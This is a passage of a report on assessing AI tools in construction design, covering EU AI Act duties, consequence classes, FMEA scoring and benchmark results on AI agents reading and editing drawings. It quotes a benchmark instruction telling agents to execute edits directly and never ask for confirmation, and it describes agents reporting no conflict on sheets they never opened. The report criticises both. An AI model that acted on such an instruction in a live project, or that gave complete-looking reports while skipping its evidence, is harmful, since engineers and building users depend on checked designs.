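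No exemption is available for a system that profiles individuals. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or movements. Samsami concludes that a crew-allocation function that builds behavioural profiles is always high-risk, and places subcontractor scoring in the same class. The conclusion about subcontractors is less certain because the draft guidelines distinguish between individuals and companies. Scoring a roofing company entirely on its delivery record may not count as profiling, although scoring a self-employed roofer is more likely to.

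A contractor can also take on a provider's duties without writing any software. If it buys a camera system meant for tracking progress and uses it to score individual bricklayers, this change of purpose can make it the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The amended article would require the original supplier to disclose known limitations and failure modes and to give access for testing, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

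Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Samsami puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Software that infers resentment from a bricklayer's face would clearly breach the ban. Samsami considers it unresolved whether the exception covers detecting fatigue in an equipment cab. Recital 18 of the Act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion, and mentions detecting it in professional drivers to prevent accidents. There is therefore a good case that a module that only detects drowsiness in a crane operator is lawful. If it also inferred stress or anger, the contractor would need the safety exception, and the draft guidelines class emotion recognition under that exception as high-risk.

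Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article does not limit how many outputs one person may oversee. The July amendment did not change this article or the rules on worker management, profiling and emotion recognition at work.

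### Excavators, lifts and hoists

An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I and needs an assessment by an outside body. This could apply to AI that stops an excavator's arm when somebody steps too close.

The July amendment moved machinery law to a part of Annex I where only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. That regulation becomes the main framework for AI safety functions in machines, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

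The Lifts Directive stays in the part of Annex I where the AI Act's own requirements apply, so those requirements could apply to a safety component in the clinic's passenger lift. The directive excludes construction site hoists, which come under machinery law. Neither law covers software that reads drawings or rates photographs in an office, because that software is not part of a machine or a lift.

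### Later dates for most duties

The duties for uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for Annex I products to 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

A supplier that has sold a crew-allocation system before December 2027 can keep selling the same version without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A contractor should therefore ask when the supplier first sold the version on offer, since two similar products could be subject to different duties for years.

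The ban on emotion recognition in the workplace has applied since February 2025, and the Act's transparency duties since August 2026. Every firm that uses AI in its work, even if only to rate cracks, is also already required to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, although the amended text does not require any particular level of knowledge.

### One platform, five legal positions

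Samsami's preprint, which has not yet been through a journal's peer review, applies these rules to the five functions of the hypothetical bridge-repair platform.

| Function | What it writes | Legal position according to Samsami |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing specifications | Warnings of non-compliance and draft replies to queries | Transparency duties only |
| Rating structural condition | Condition ratings in the asset register | Outside the high-risk class, but subject to US inspection and licensing rules |
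| Allocating crews and scoring subcontractors | Crew assignments and performance scores | High-risk, with no exemption |
| Monitoring site safety | Records of missing protective equipment, entry to exclusion zones and operator fatigue | High-risk, and possibly a banned use |
| Forecasting schedule and cost | Forecasts of delay and advice on contingency | No duties under the laws reviewed |

A contractor that gave the whole platform one classification would misclassify four of the five functions. Samsami therefore recommends that the contractor classify each function before use and record the date and a named owner. The analysis applies both EU and US law to the bridge, which is in no particular country, but a real bridge would normally come under only one of them. In Europe, the US requirements for a team leader at the bridge and an engineer in responsible charge would not apply, so the condition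 ratings would depend on national inspection rules.

The five functions also use each other's results. The delay forecasts use condition ratings, and the subcontractor scores use warnings from the specification review. Suppose the specification review misreads a clause and wrongly reports a self-employed steel fixer three times. His score falls, and he loses the next job. Samsami would give each of these connections its own owner, much as construction projects appoint a coordinator when several contractors share a site.

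Links between the AI functions may also affect which legal duties apply. The draft guidelines treat linked AI systems, including agents, as one system when their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. The specification review is subject only to transparency duties when used alone, but it could become part of a high-risk system once its warnings influence who gets work. The contractor should therefore classify each function separately and then check where its output goes.

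### The contractors' case for existing law

The European Construction Industry Federation (FIEC), which represents contractors, opposes new layers of liability where existing law is enforced. According to Samsami, FIEC's 2025 position paper makes this conditional on documented AI use that human experts can audit and trace. For example, if a wrong bar schedule leads to a cracked beam, the client can already claim against the contractor or designer, whatever software produced the schedule. Sorting every function into a legal class would add work without improving the beam.

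FIEC made a similar argument in June 2026 about a proposed Construction Services Act, which was not about AI. Agence Europe's *European construction sector doubts need for new legislative initiative* reports that FIEC and the construction unions pointed to effective national systems for safety, qualifications and supervision. EFCA, the European federation of engineering consultancies, welcomed the proposal to amend the AI Act but wanted further clarification and guidance for the sector, according to infra.global's *EFCA publishes position paper on AI and Data Acts*.

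FIEC's argument is fairly strong for design errors. A client can see a cracked beam and has a contract, and the AI Act's high-risk list barely covers design. The argument is much weaker for worker management. A labourer who gets fewer shifts may never learn that software ranked him, so he has no reason to bring a claim. Liability also comes after the damage, but a firm has to decide whether to use the tool before any damage occurs.

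FIEC's condition also matters a great deal. A year after a missed crack, the parties can trace the error only if someone kept the photograph and a record of the model version, the original rating and any override. Firms under commercial pressure may not keep such records unless a law, a client or an insurer requires them.

### What measurement would require

A function can miss 1 severe crack in 20 even when it has been signed off, its risk register is complete and its legal classification is correct. The main argument for measurement is that nobody involved may know that figure without it. Bridge owners already expect test results for steel and concrete, and would not accept a batch of bolts based only on the supplier's policies.

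The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, in four parts called GOVERN, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE. As Samsami explains, MEASURE calls for evidence that a system performs well in conditions similar to those of its intended use, and for a record of how far the results apply beyond the conditions tested. The county would therefore need results from its own wet and salt-stained decks, and a note that those results do not apply to brick tunnels.

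NIST does not set a tolerable level of risk, so the county would still have to decide whether missing 1 severe crack in 20 is acceptable. That might depend on whether an inspector also looks at every deck.

Samsami argues that people who assess AI risks nearly always assert probabilities instead of measuring them, and that suppliers in this sector publish no failure rates. Some rates would be fairly easy to measure. For a tool that answers questions about specifications, Samsami suggests writing test questions directly from the governing text and using the text to check the answers. A tester could ask for the minimum concrete cover in 300 situations and compare each answer with the code. Samsami cites research that measured failure rates in another field, where commercial legal research tools invented material in 17 to 33 per cent of queries.

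This method does not work well for crack ratings, because no written text gives the right answer for a photograph. The county would need experienced inspectors to rate the same cracks at the bridge, and the inspectors might disagree on some ratings.

### Review capacity as a number

Samsami also wants the firm to quantify human review in a way that an auditor can check, by comparing how many outputs its reviewers can handle with how many the tool produces.

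Suppose the county's function sends 400 photographs a day to an inspector who needs three minutes for each, or 20 hours in total. If he has five hours available, he can review only 100 of them. The county would have to provide four inspectors, process fewer photographs or change its intervention threshold. If it changes nothing, the inspector will probably spend 45 seconds on each photograph, and the records will still show that a person reviewed all 400.

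Numbers can also mislead if the assessor doesn't specify what they cover. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) scores likelihood from 1 (a probability below 5 per cent) to 5 (above 80 per cent), then multiplies it by an impact score from 1 to 5. If a function misses 4 per cent of severe cracks, the likelihood of missing any single crack scores 1. But if the county has 100 severe cracks in a year and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is about 98 per cent, which scores 5. With the maximum impact score, the function's risk score is therefore 5 for one crack and 25 for the whole year. A useful register would state the period and the number of cases.

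The toolkit acknowledges that there is little historical data on AI risks and suggests that teams combine the available records with model tests, expert judgement and trials in a safe environment. This is less demanding than requiring a measured error rate before approval, and more realistic for many organisations.

### Small firms and the cost of testing

The most practical objection to measurement is that small firms see too few cases to do it. Suppose a six-person surveying practice finds 30 loose panels a year. To be 95 per cent confident that a tool misses fewer than 1 in 200, the practice would have to test it on about 600 panels known to be loose, and the tool would have to find every one. Collecting that many would take 20 years, and the supplier would have replaced the model many times by then.

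Small firms make up much of the market. The EU's July amendment, which notes that most companies in the Union are small or medium-sized, softened the staff-training duty partly because of the burden on smaller firms. The European Council of Civil Engineers (ECCE) has called for sector-specific guidance and for support for small and medium-sized firms. If every user had to run a full trial, large contractors could adopt useful tools while small practices went without them or used them unofficially.

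Firms could share the work. A supplier with 200 surveying practices as customers could assemble panels from all of them and publish the results by wall type and weather. *Artificial Intelligence in UK Construction* (2025), from the Civil Engineering Contractors Association, recommends exploring a confidential reporting system for AI risk in construction. Such reports could show that a tool misses panels in shadow, but they could not give an error rate, because ten reported misses might come from 100 loose panels or from 100,000.

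A small practice can also choose a use that needs less evidence. It could inspect every wall it would have inspected anyway and use the tool only to suggest further places to look. If the tool then missed a panel, the building would be no worse off than it would have been after an ordinary inspection, provided the surveyor does not become less careful because the tool found nothing. A practice that wants the tool to replace part of the inspection needs much stronger evidence, even if it is expensive.

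### Where the four views part

The four views differ first on what the county that wants AI to rate its cracks should assess. An engineer who relies on professional responsibility would assess the inspection report that will be signed. RICS would have a firm assess the system for its purpose, possibly through one policy for a whole type of service. Under the AI Act, the assessment covers the purpose the provider intended and may combine linked systems. Someone who wants measurements would consider even one function too broad to assess as a unit if it works on dry decks and fails on wet ones.

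The two approaches also differ on whether the county can know the tool's failure rate before use, which it must know to rely on measured performance. RICS accepts a likelihood expressed in words, and an engineer who checks every rating may see no need for a rate. The AI Act would require the provider of a high-risk system to declare its accuracy, but the crack-rating tool probably falls outside that class.

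Data bias is hard for a buyer to detect. RICS tells firms to ask about the training data but lets them proceed without an answer. EU law sets quality requirements for the data behind high-risk systems, but these again may not help the county. A trial could expose poor results on salt-stained decks without access to the training images, but only if it included such decks. An engineer who reviews one rating at a time might correct several similar errors before noticing the pattern.

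When a person must step in is equally unsettled. The licensing bodies want the engineer in control before and during the work, while RICS allows random sampling when a tool produces large numbers of outputs. Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not specify when an overseer must look at a particular output. Someone who favours measurement would use the error rate, the consequences of a missed error and the hours available for review to set the threshold for stepping in.

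All four views depend at some stage on a person noticing that the tool is wrong. The professional bodies largely trust a competent reviewer to notice, and the AI Act requires systems that allow a person to do so. Samsami cites decades of research on automation bias as a reason to demand proof. If the inspector accepts nearly every rating the tool proposes, the county cannot tell from its records whether the ratings were good or the inspector had stopped checking them.

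## Setting the scope of the decision and grading the consequences of error

An inspector's check matters more for some of an AI tool's crack ratings than for others. Before the county can tell which, it has to decide what to assess. It could assess the supplier's whole platform once, the crack-rating function once, or each rating as it arrives.

### Product, function or individual output

Assessing the whole product takes the least work, because the firm writes one document for one purchase. This approach fails when a product's functions have very different consequences, as those of the bridge-repair platform with five agents did. Assessing each output would be the most precise, since a crack over a bearing matters more than one in a parapet. But outputs exist only once the county is using the tool, whereas it can assess a function before the first rating.

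Assessing each function, as Samsami recommends, means more paperwork. A firm with 60 AI features across its office software might reasonably refuse to write 60 full assessments.

Australia's government uses a short first stage to identify AI uses that don't need a full assessment. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, a team rates nine risks of one AI use as low, medium or high, giving reasons of no more than 200 words for each. If every risk is low, the team can stop once a senior sponsor agrees. Otherwise it must complete a full assessment, change the use or its controls until all nine risks are low, or abandon the use. Suppose the short stage takes an hour and a full assessment takes 16. A firm with 60 AI features, ten of which need a full assessment, would spend 220 hours, compared with 960 if it fully assessed them all.

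The agency's risk matrix combines likelihood with consequence, and it never rates a major or severe consequence as low risk, even when the likelihood is "rare". A team therefore can't skip the full assessment of a crack-rating function by arguing that misses hardly ever happen. It could still avoid the assessment by counting controls that it has only planned, which the ratings allow. A construction firm that borrows the method should count only controls that already work. It would also need to add structural failure to the nine risks, which the agency wrote for government services.

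*RAI Risk Assessment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, warns that too much assessment can draw attention and resources away from reducing the risks. For example, an engineer who spends two days documenting an email assistant has less time to test the function that sizes beams.

Assessing functions separately can also miss inconsistencies between them, and more paperwork won't fix that. Qin and colleagues note that researchers evaluate most language-model systems for the industry on specific tasks or finished products, and seldom on whether the work stays consistent from start to finish. For the clinic, one function could correctly size a nine-metre beam while another correctly draws the eight-metre beam still in the model, and both would pass their own tests. The firm should run a few beams through the whole chain, from calculation to bar schedule, and compare the span at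 each step.

The firm still has to decide what counts as one function. A practical rule is to split a function whenever two uses would lead to different decisions. If a firm would let an assistant look up door widths but not concrete cover in the code, it has two functions to assess, even though staff type both questions into the same box.

### Writing the decision scope

A decision scope should let someone who has never met the supplier tell whether the firm allows a particular use. For a function that suggests sizes for concrete beams, it might read as follows.

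| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Suggest a trial depth and width for rectangular reinforced-concrete beams |
| Decision it may influence | The engineer's choice of a starting size, before the full calculation |
| Projects and materials | New houses, offices and clinics of up to four storeys; ordinary concrete; spans of 4 to 10 metres |
| Code edition | First-generation Eurocodes with the UK National Annexes |
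| May read | Spans and loads in the project model |
| May write | A separate list of suggestions |
| Who uses the output | Structural engineers who can size a beam by hand |
| Excluded uses | Final design, existing buildings, and beams that carry columns from the floors above |

"Supports structural design" would be too broad to be useful as a task description, because it covers everything from a trial beam size to the final reinforcement. The entry on the decision is just as important. An engineer who uses the suggested size as a starting point will still calculate the beam, but a cost consultant who uses the same size in a tender will not.

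The code edition needs its own line because UK practice is about to change. The first generation of Eurocodes still applies, according to the catalogue entry for *Eurocode* (2023) from BSI, the British standards body. BSI will withdraw the UK versions of that generation on 30 March 2028, as its *Eurocodes from European ambition to the next generation of structural standards* explains. A project that starts in 2027 may well finish in 2029, so "current Eurocodes" could refer to two different editions on the same job.

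A firm should record its reason for each exclusion. The Institution of Structural Engineers suggests, for security reasons, keeping AI tools away from hospitals, banks, rail bridges, power stations and projects with non-disclosure agreements. A stolen database of past projects could give a criminal the layout of a bank. That exclusion depends on what the tool stores, whereas beams that carry columns are excluded because of what happens if the size is wrong. If a supplier stops keeping drawings, a firm that recorded its reasons will know which exclusion it can reconsider.

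### Suggesting a size or writing it into the shared model

Suppose the function proposes a beam 450 millimetres deep where the clinic's new span needs 600. If the function can only make suggestions, the figure stays in a list until an engineer uses it. If it writes the size into the shared model, the ventilation designer may run a duct through the extra 150 millimetres the beam needs, and the cost consultant may count too little concrete. Both would be relying on AI without having chosen to, and perhaps without knowing it. Correcting the same error would then involve three firms.

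The software that connects an AI assistant to a building model partly determines what the assistant can change. Autodesk offers an official connector for its building-modelling program, Revit. *Introducing the Revit Public MCP Server* (Autodesk, 2026) describes it as a way for AI assistants to read and understand a model. In AEC Magazine's *Giving AI actual write access in Revit*, a tester found that this connector could not change the model. Revit's built-in assistant could create schedules and tag rooms, but it couldn't alter anything that already existed, including the name of a schedule it had just made. The tester also tried a chain of tools with write access. This handled walls, ceilings and windows but got the dimensions of stairs wrong, and its version of Mies van der Rohe's Farnsworth House was recognisable but unusable.

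Some connectors offer settings in between. According to its developers, AEC Model Bridge, an open-source project, lets an assistant read a Revit model immediately but by default blocks changes until a person approves a plan. Bimwright, another Revit connector, has a read-only setting. It also groups a batch of edits into one undo step and reverses the whole batch if any command fails. This prevents half-finished edits, but it doesn't catch a command that runs without errors and sets the beam to the wrong depth of 450 millimetres.

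The instructions a firm gives an agent can weaken such safeguards. *BIM-Edit* (2026), a benchmark in which language models edit building model files, instructs the models to use sensible defaults for missing values, execute commands directly and never ask for confirmation. That is reasonable in a test, where the edits run in an isolated environment. On the clinic, however, the agent should stop and ask if a concrete strength is missing.

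A firm should check an AI tool's permissions against the approved scope after every software update. If it approved "the Revit AI connector" when the connector was read-only, the approval would appear to cover a later version that can delete beams.

### Consequence classes in structural design

A firm should grade the consequence of an error first, because it can often do so before it knows the tool's error rate. Structural engineers in Europe can already use the three consequence classes in BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), the British edition of the Eurocode on the basis of structural design. Its guidance suggests a reliability target and a level of design supervision for each class.

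| Class | Risk to life if it fails | Examples | Who checks the design | Minimum β over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Low | Farm storage buildings, greenhouses | The person who prepared it | 3.3 |
| CC2 | Medium | Homes, offices | A different person, under the organisation's procedure | 3.8 |
| CC3 | High | Grandstands, concert halls | A different organisation | 4.3 |

The reliability index β is a compact way to write a small probability of failure, Φ(−β), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Over 50 years, the three values of β correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 2,000, 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 117,000. Designers can also multiply unfavourable loads by 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 according to the class. For the highest class, however, the guidance normally recommends other measures, such as stricter checking, over this increase.

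Site inspection follows the same steps, from self-inspection to inspection by a third party. Part of a structure can have a higher or lower class than the whole, so a canopy over a concert hall's bicycle racks does not have to be in the same class as the hall. The middle class is broad. According to Infosteel's *Steel Buildings in Europe*, another Eurocode divides it in two and puts blocks of flats 5 to 15 storeys high in the upper group.

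*EN 1990 'Eurocode'* (Formichi, 2025) explains that the second generation adds a class at each end. NSAI's *prEN 1990 Eurocode Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2020), a draft that the Irish standards body circulated for comment, sets the class by the worse of two kinds of harm: death or injury, and economic, social or environmental damage. Under the draft, designers must check their own work on every job, whatever further check the class requires.

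### How far the classes transfer to AI tools

DIBt, the German building authority, calls consequence classes a tool for risk assessment, and firms could borrow much from them when assessing AI. The most useful idea to borrow is using a more independent checker when the possible harm is greater.

Under the checking levels, an engineer who asks an AI tool for a beam size and then reviews the answer has prepared the design, so the review counts as self-checking. An office building in CC2 would still need a check by a different person. A concert hall needs a check by another organisation, but if that organisation uses the same AI tool, it may repeat the same mistake. A firm should therefore ask its outside checkers which tools they use.

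The failure probabilities don't transfer to gross errors. According to Formichi's slides, EN 1990 makes no allowance for gross human errors. *Target Reliability*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), likewise makes its targets conditional on quality management intended to avoid them. A wrong span is one such error. If an agent designs the clinic's beam for eight metres and the contractor builds it at nine, the bending moment is about 27 per cent higher than the agent calculated. Eurocode design normally multiplies permanent loads by 1.35, so the beam might well hold under ordinary loads. But that margin is meant for loads heavier than expected, and the error would use up most of it.

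The classes also cover only structural failure. Formichi lists wall cladding, suspended ceilings and electrical equipment among the elements with the lowest consequence of failure. A building's frame can survive losing its cladding, but burning cladding can spread fire up a whole tower. An AI function that selects cladding needs a grade that accounts for fire, and a function that scores subcontractors would have no structural class.

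### Reversibility, shared errors and late discovery

Two errors in the same class can have very different consequences. An undo command restores the model, but it doesn't correct a drawing that the steel fabricator has already downloaded or the bars already bent from it. For each function, the firm should identify the first step that it can't easily reverse, such as issuing drawings, ordering steel or pouring concrete.

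EN 1990 grades the consequences of failure for one structure at a time. This suits an engineer's mistake on a single job, but a tool may repeat its error on every job. Suppose one of a tool's functions specifies 10 millimetres too little concrete cover for car parks exposed to de-icing salt, and a firm uses it on 40 of them. If each repair costs £50,000, the total is £2 million, and the owners may all need repairs in the same few years. The firm could limit the function to five projects until an independent checker has reviewed them.

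The assessment should also record when ordinary work would reveal the error. A joiner will usually notice a wrong door width when measuring the opening, but too little concrete cover may go unnoticed until rust stains appear years later. A simple rule would be to raise a function's grade by one if its errors are hard to reverse, spread across many projects or stay hidden until the building is in use.

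### Failure mode and effects analysis

A grade for the whole function doesn't show the firm which failure to deal with first. Manufacturers often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for this, and CSIRO lists it among the methods for assessing AI risks. A team writes down each failure mode and its effect, then scores its severity, occurrence and detection, each from 1 to 10. A 10 for severity means the worst outcome, a 10 for occurrence means the failure is very likely, and a 10 for detection means nobody could catch it in advance. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

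The scores below are hypothetical. The missed crack gets a low detection score because a team leader also inspects the deck.

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report gives the right concrete cover but cites the wrong code clause | Someone corrects and reissues the page | 2 | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| The tool misses a severe crack in a bridge deck | Part of the deck could fail under traffic | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
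| The tool marks down subcontractors with few past jobs | A competent roofer loses work | 6 | 5 | 8 | 240 |

### Why multiplying the scores misleads

The wrong clause and the missed crack both score 40 (2 × 4 × 5 and 10 × 2 × 2), yet only the crack could kill anyone. There are 21 combinations of scores that give 40. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) shows that the 1,000 possible combinations produce only 120 different products. In one of its car industry examples, a dangerous failure that affects one vehicle in three without warning gets the same number as an equally common flaw in fit and finish, because engineers have a fair chance of catching the dangerous failure before production.

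The scores are only ranks, so a severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) makes the same criticism and adds that small changes in a score do not always affect the product equally. Raising an occurrence score from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds 11 per cent. The UK government's AI Risk Management Toolkit also multiplies scores, so it has the same problem. Multiplication is sound when the numbers are real quantities, such as a 1 in 5,000 chance of a £2 million repair.

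The detection score is especially easy to abuse when a person reviews the tool's output. A team can enter 2 instead of 8 because "an engineer reviews the output", which cuts the product of the risk scores by three-quarters even though nobody has tested whether the engineer finds such errors.

Wheeler would keep the three rankings but give each a scale of 1 to 5 and write them side by side as a code, with severity first. The missed crack might become 511, the biased score 334 and the wrong clause 123, which puts the crack at the top instead of tied for last. Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, a software supplier's guide, describes another solution from a car industry handbook. Teams look up the three ratings together in a table of priorities instead of multiplying them, because multiplication can hide a high severity.

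One reader of Wheeler's column objected that 799 would rank below 811. A serious failure that is almost certain and nearly impossible to detect would then come after a slightly worse one that is rare and easy to catch. This is a good objection if the firm works through the list strictly in order. It matters less if the firm uses severity to decide which failures need a control before anyone uses the tool, and considers occurrence and detection when it chooses that control. For example, a contractor could then look at how the tool treats roofers before it has solved the problem of missed cracks.

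Wheeler says he never uses FMEA because ratings of likelihood are so subjective, though he thinks it is better than nothing before production, when no data are available. A firm assessing an AI tool before use often has no data either, and the occurrence rating of 2 for the missed crack is a guess until somebody counts how many cracks the tool misses.

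## How the tools fail, and whether the rate can be known before use

A firm has to know which errors to look for before it can count them, because errors such as inventing a clause and attaching the right dimension to the wrong bar have different causes. Researchers published several counts in 2026, mostly for language models that read drawings, build analysis models or check designs against a code. The same model can do very well on one task and very badly on another, so no single figure describes its performance.

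### Invented clauses, old editions and stale values

A language model that has never seen the relevant clause may make one up, and extra training on building codes does not necessarily prevent this. In *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) explain that training on worked examples can encourage invention because the model learns to always give an answer and never express uncertainty. They trained a model to turn Singapore's building regulations into outlines of checking programs, then added a second round of training that rewarded outlines close to those from a real project. The second round reduced the differences from the reference outlines by up to 21 per cent in structure and 41 per cent in wording. These figures measure resemblance, so an outline could score well and still omit an exemption. Some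 test examples also shared regulation text with the training examples, so the result is a weak guide to how the model would handle an unfamiliar clause.

A superseded clause is harder to spot than an invented one. If the clinic's engineer keeps both generations of the Eurocodes in one folder, an assistant may quote a real, correctly numbered clause from the edition that doesn't apply to the project. A reviewer who looks up the clause will find it, and will catch the error only by noticing that it comes from the wrong edition.

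Building models also contain out-of-date values. A designer might narrow a parking bay from 2.4 to 2.3 metres and leave "2.4" in the bay's stored width. Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARCHER* that a program will get such a bay wrong if it reads the stored width, but right if it measures the drawn outline. Measuring the outline fails, however, when somebody has drawn the bay as loose lines that enclose no area. None of the four methods they compare handles a column standing in the bay.

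### Checking a design against the code

Anand and colleagues, who work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, use a language model to write a checking program rather than to judge each building. Experts first set out the rule as a flow chart and label the elements of a sample building with the correct verdicts. AI agents then write a program, run it on the sample and revise it until its verdicts match the experts' labels or the agents run out of attempts. The finished program follows fixed steps, so it gives the same verdict on the same building every time, and an engineer can read its code.

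The program can also leave a decision to a person. The experts' flow chart requires parking bays to be at least 2.4 by 4.8 metres, but it sends any bay with a side of 10 metres or more to a person, because the bay is probably modelled or labelled wrongly.

The researchers tested programs for ten rules on 270 labelled elements that the agents had not worked with. They used a score that penalises omissions:

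*score = elements with the correct verdict ÷ all elements that the program or the experts labelled*

If the experts label four bays and the program labels three of them correctly but leaves the fourth unlabelled, it scores 75 per cent. A simpler measure that counted only the bays the program labelled would give it 100 per cent.

With the full system, GPT-5.5 scored 97.6 per cent, DeepSeek-v4-flash 95.4 per cent, and GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers ran on a single in-house machine, 55.6 per cent. Newer versions of the first two models have since come out. The four models in the study averaged 85 per cent with the full system and 47 per cent when they wrote a program without any sample building to test it on.

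The stronger models did well, but a firm would probably get worse results. The researchers tested their own system, and they scored the best version of the program that each run produced. A firm checking a new building could not tell which version was best unless it already had the answers. The score also gives a wrong "pass" the same weight as a false alarm, although a false alarm may waste only a few minutes and a wrong "pass" could leave a building with an escape stair that is too narrow.

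### Evidence that the tool never finds

A tool can state a rule correctly and still miss the drawing sheet that breaks it. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 196 tasks based on documents from public-sector projects. In many of the tasks, experts had planted an error, such as a reference to a detail that doesn't exist or a specification that contradicts a drawing. The study tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Three of the four authors work at Nomic, and the study also measures how much Nomic's document-reading tools help.

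Agents often failed before they could start reasoning because they could not find the right sheet or document. On questions about construction details, the four models averaged 46 out of 100 with ordinary tools and 79 with Nomic's. When looking for conflicts between specifications and drawings, they averaged 39 and 59. The authors have an interest in this comparison, but the explanation is plausible. In 77 per cent of runs, the agent converted the drawings to plain text, which keeps the words and loses most of the layout.

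Missing evidence is dangerous because the agent's report looks the same as it would if there were no problem. If a specification requires 40 millimetres of concrete cover and one detail shows 30, an agent that never opens the detail will report no conflict. A firm can reduce the risk by requiring a log of the sheets the agent opened, so that a reviewer can at least see which ones it missed.

When the agents reviewed submittals, the product documents that a contractor sends for approval before ordering, they also reported many problems that weren't there. No model scored above 23 out of 100 on this task. Mankodiya and colleagues acknowledge that this task involves professional judgement, so a reasonable engineer might have accepted some of the findings that their scoring rejected.

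### A number attached to the wrong object

Reading "40" correctly is little use if the tool assigns it to the wrong bar. Drawings link numbers to objects with thin lines, section marks and reference levels, which a tool has to follow. AEC-Bench has 14 tasks on callouts, which are notes with a line to the part they describe. In ten of these tasks, an agent could find the planted error only by tracing that line, and the four models averaged 5 per cent. In two others, the error could be found from the wording alone, and the average was 100 per cent. Nomic's tools slightly lowered the average for callouts, so better searching did not help the agents work out where a line ended.

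Each model attempted each task once. With 14 tasks, one lucky answer raises a model's score by about 7 percentage points, so the ranking of the four models on callouts is unreliable. The gap between 5 and 100 per cent is much less likely to be due to luck.

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did far better on a different test of the same skill. Zheng and colleagues wrote 1,800 questions about single sheets in which each wrong option results from a particular misreading, such as measuring a height from the wrong level. Each question has six options, one to four of them correct, and an answer counts as correct only if it includes all the correct options and no others. GPT-6 Astra answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly, ranging from 87 per cent on what a count or quantity includes to 96 per cent on looking up values in tables. The drawings and questions differ from those in AEC-Bench, so this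 does not prove that GPT-6 Astra would trace callouts reliably.

It was also good at finding the right sheets. On 330 questions that need several sheets, its accuracy fell only from 96.1 to 94.5 per cent when it had to find the sheets itself in a set of about 30 pages. The accuracy of the smallest model in the test, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 40 to 8 per cent.

A tool can find all the evidence it needs and still give the wrong answer. One question requires counting the trees on certain planted strips along a road that continues from one tree plan to the next. The first plan shows three groups of four trees and the second shows four such groups, but one group appears on both, so the answer is (3 + 4 − 1) × 4 = 24. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened every sheet they needed and correctly identified the repeated group when asked about it separately, but both answered 28, which counts the repeated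 group twice. A contractor whose software made the same mistake with piles on two foundation plans would order too many.

### From reading a drawing to revising it

The drawing tasks in this benchmark, CivilCADBench, are the most relevant to the clinic's beam. They use 232 pages of real bridge and tunnel drawings and the designers' own files. A model receives a printed page and must rebuild it as an editable file, either alone or as part of a set. In 19 further tasks, it receives an existing sheet, the rest of the set and new dimensions, and must produce the sheet the designer went on to draw. A program then compares the result with the designer's file.

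The table gives percentages. The two middle columns combine how much of the original drawing the model reproduced with how much of its output was correct.

| Model | Single-sheet questions answered correctly | Lines redrawn in the right place | Lines also on the right layer | Changed values correct in a redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93 | 96 | 60 | 48 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92 | 95 | 59 | 49 |
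| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 | 66 | 41 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60 | 84 | 63 | 38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58 | 41 | 30 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 57 | 82 | 71 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The best models read a sheet very well but got only about half of the changed values right. The one-point difference between the two GPT-6 models on redesign is too small to matter with 19 tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol has replaced GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen3.5 is an older generation than Qwen3.8.

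How well a model reads drawings is also a poor guide to how well it draws. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-5.6 Sol but redrew pages much more accurately. If a supplier demonstrates a tool by asking it questions about a drawing, the demonstration therefore gives a firm almost no evidence that the tool can edit one.

A tool's accuracy can also depend on the size of the job. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 out of 100 when it had only one page of a bridge abutment to rebuild, but 77 when the same page was part of a 13-page set. Many dimension labels in the second version were cut short or missing. The model took only about twice as many steps on a whole set as on a single page, so it did much less work on each page. A firm should therefore test a tool on sets as large as those it plans to use it for.

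### The abutment cap and the bars that did not change

One redesign task concerns an abutment cap, the concrete on top of the support at the end of a bridge. The new cap is wider and skewed, so its plan is no longer a rectangle, and its main crosswise bar grows from 3,430 to 5,042 millimetres. GPT-6 Astra updated that bar and two other types of bar correctly, but it kept the plan rectangular. It gave another bar a length of 7,902 millimetres instead of the designer's 8,712, so a steel fixer who followed the schedule would receive bars 81 centimetres too short. It also left a further type unchanged. These errors made every total in the schedule wrong.

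Errors spread in this way because most numbers on a reinforcement drawing depend on others. For bars laid at a maximum spacing *s* across a slab of width *b*, with a margin *c* at each edge, the number of bars is:

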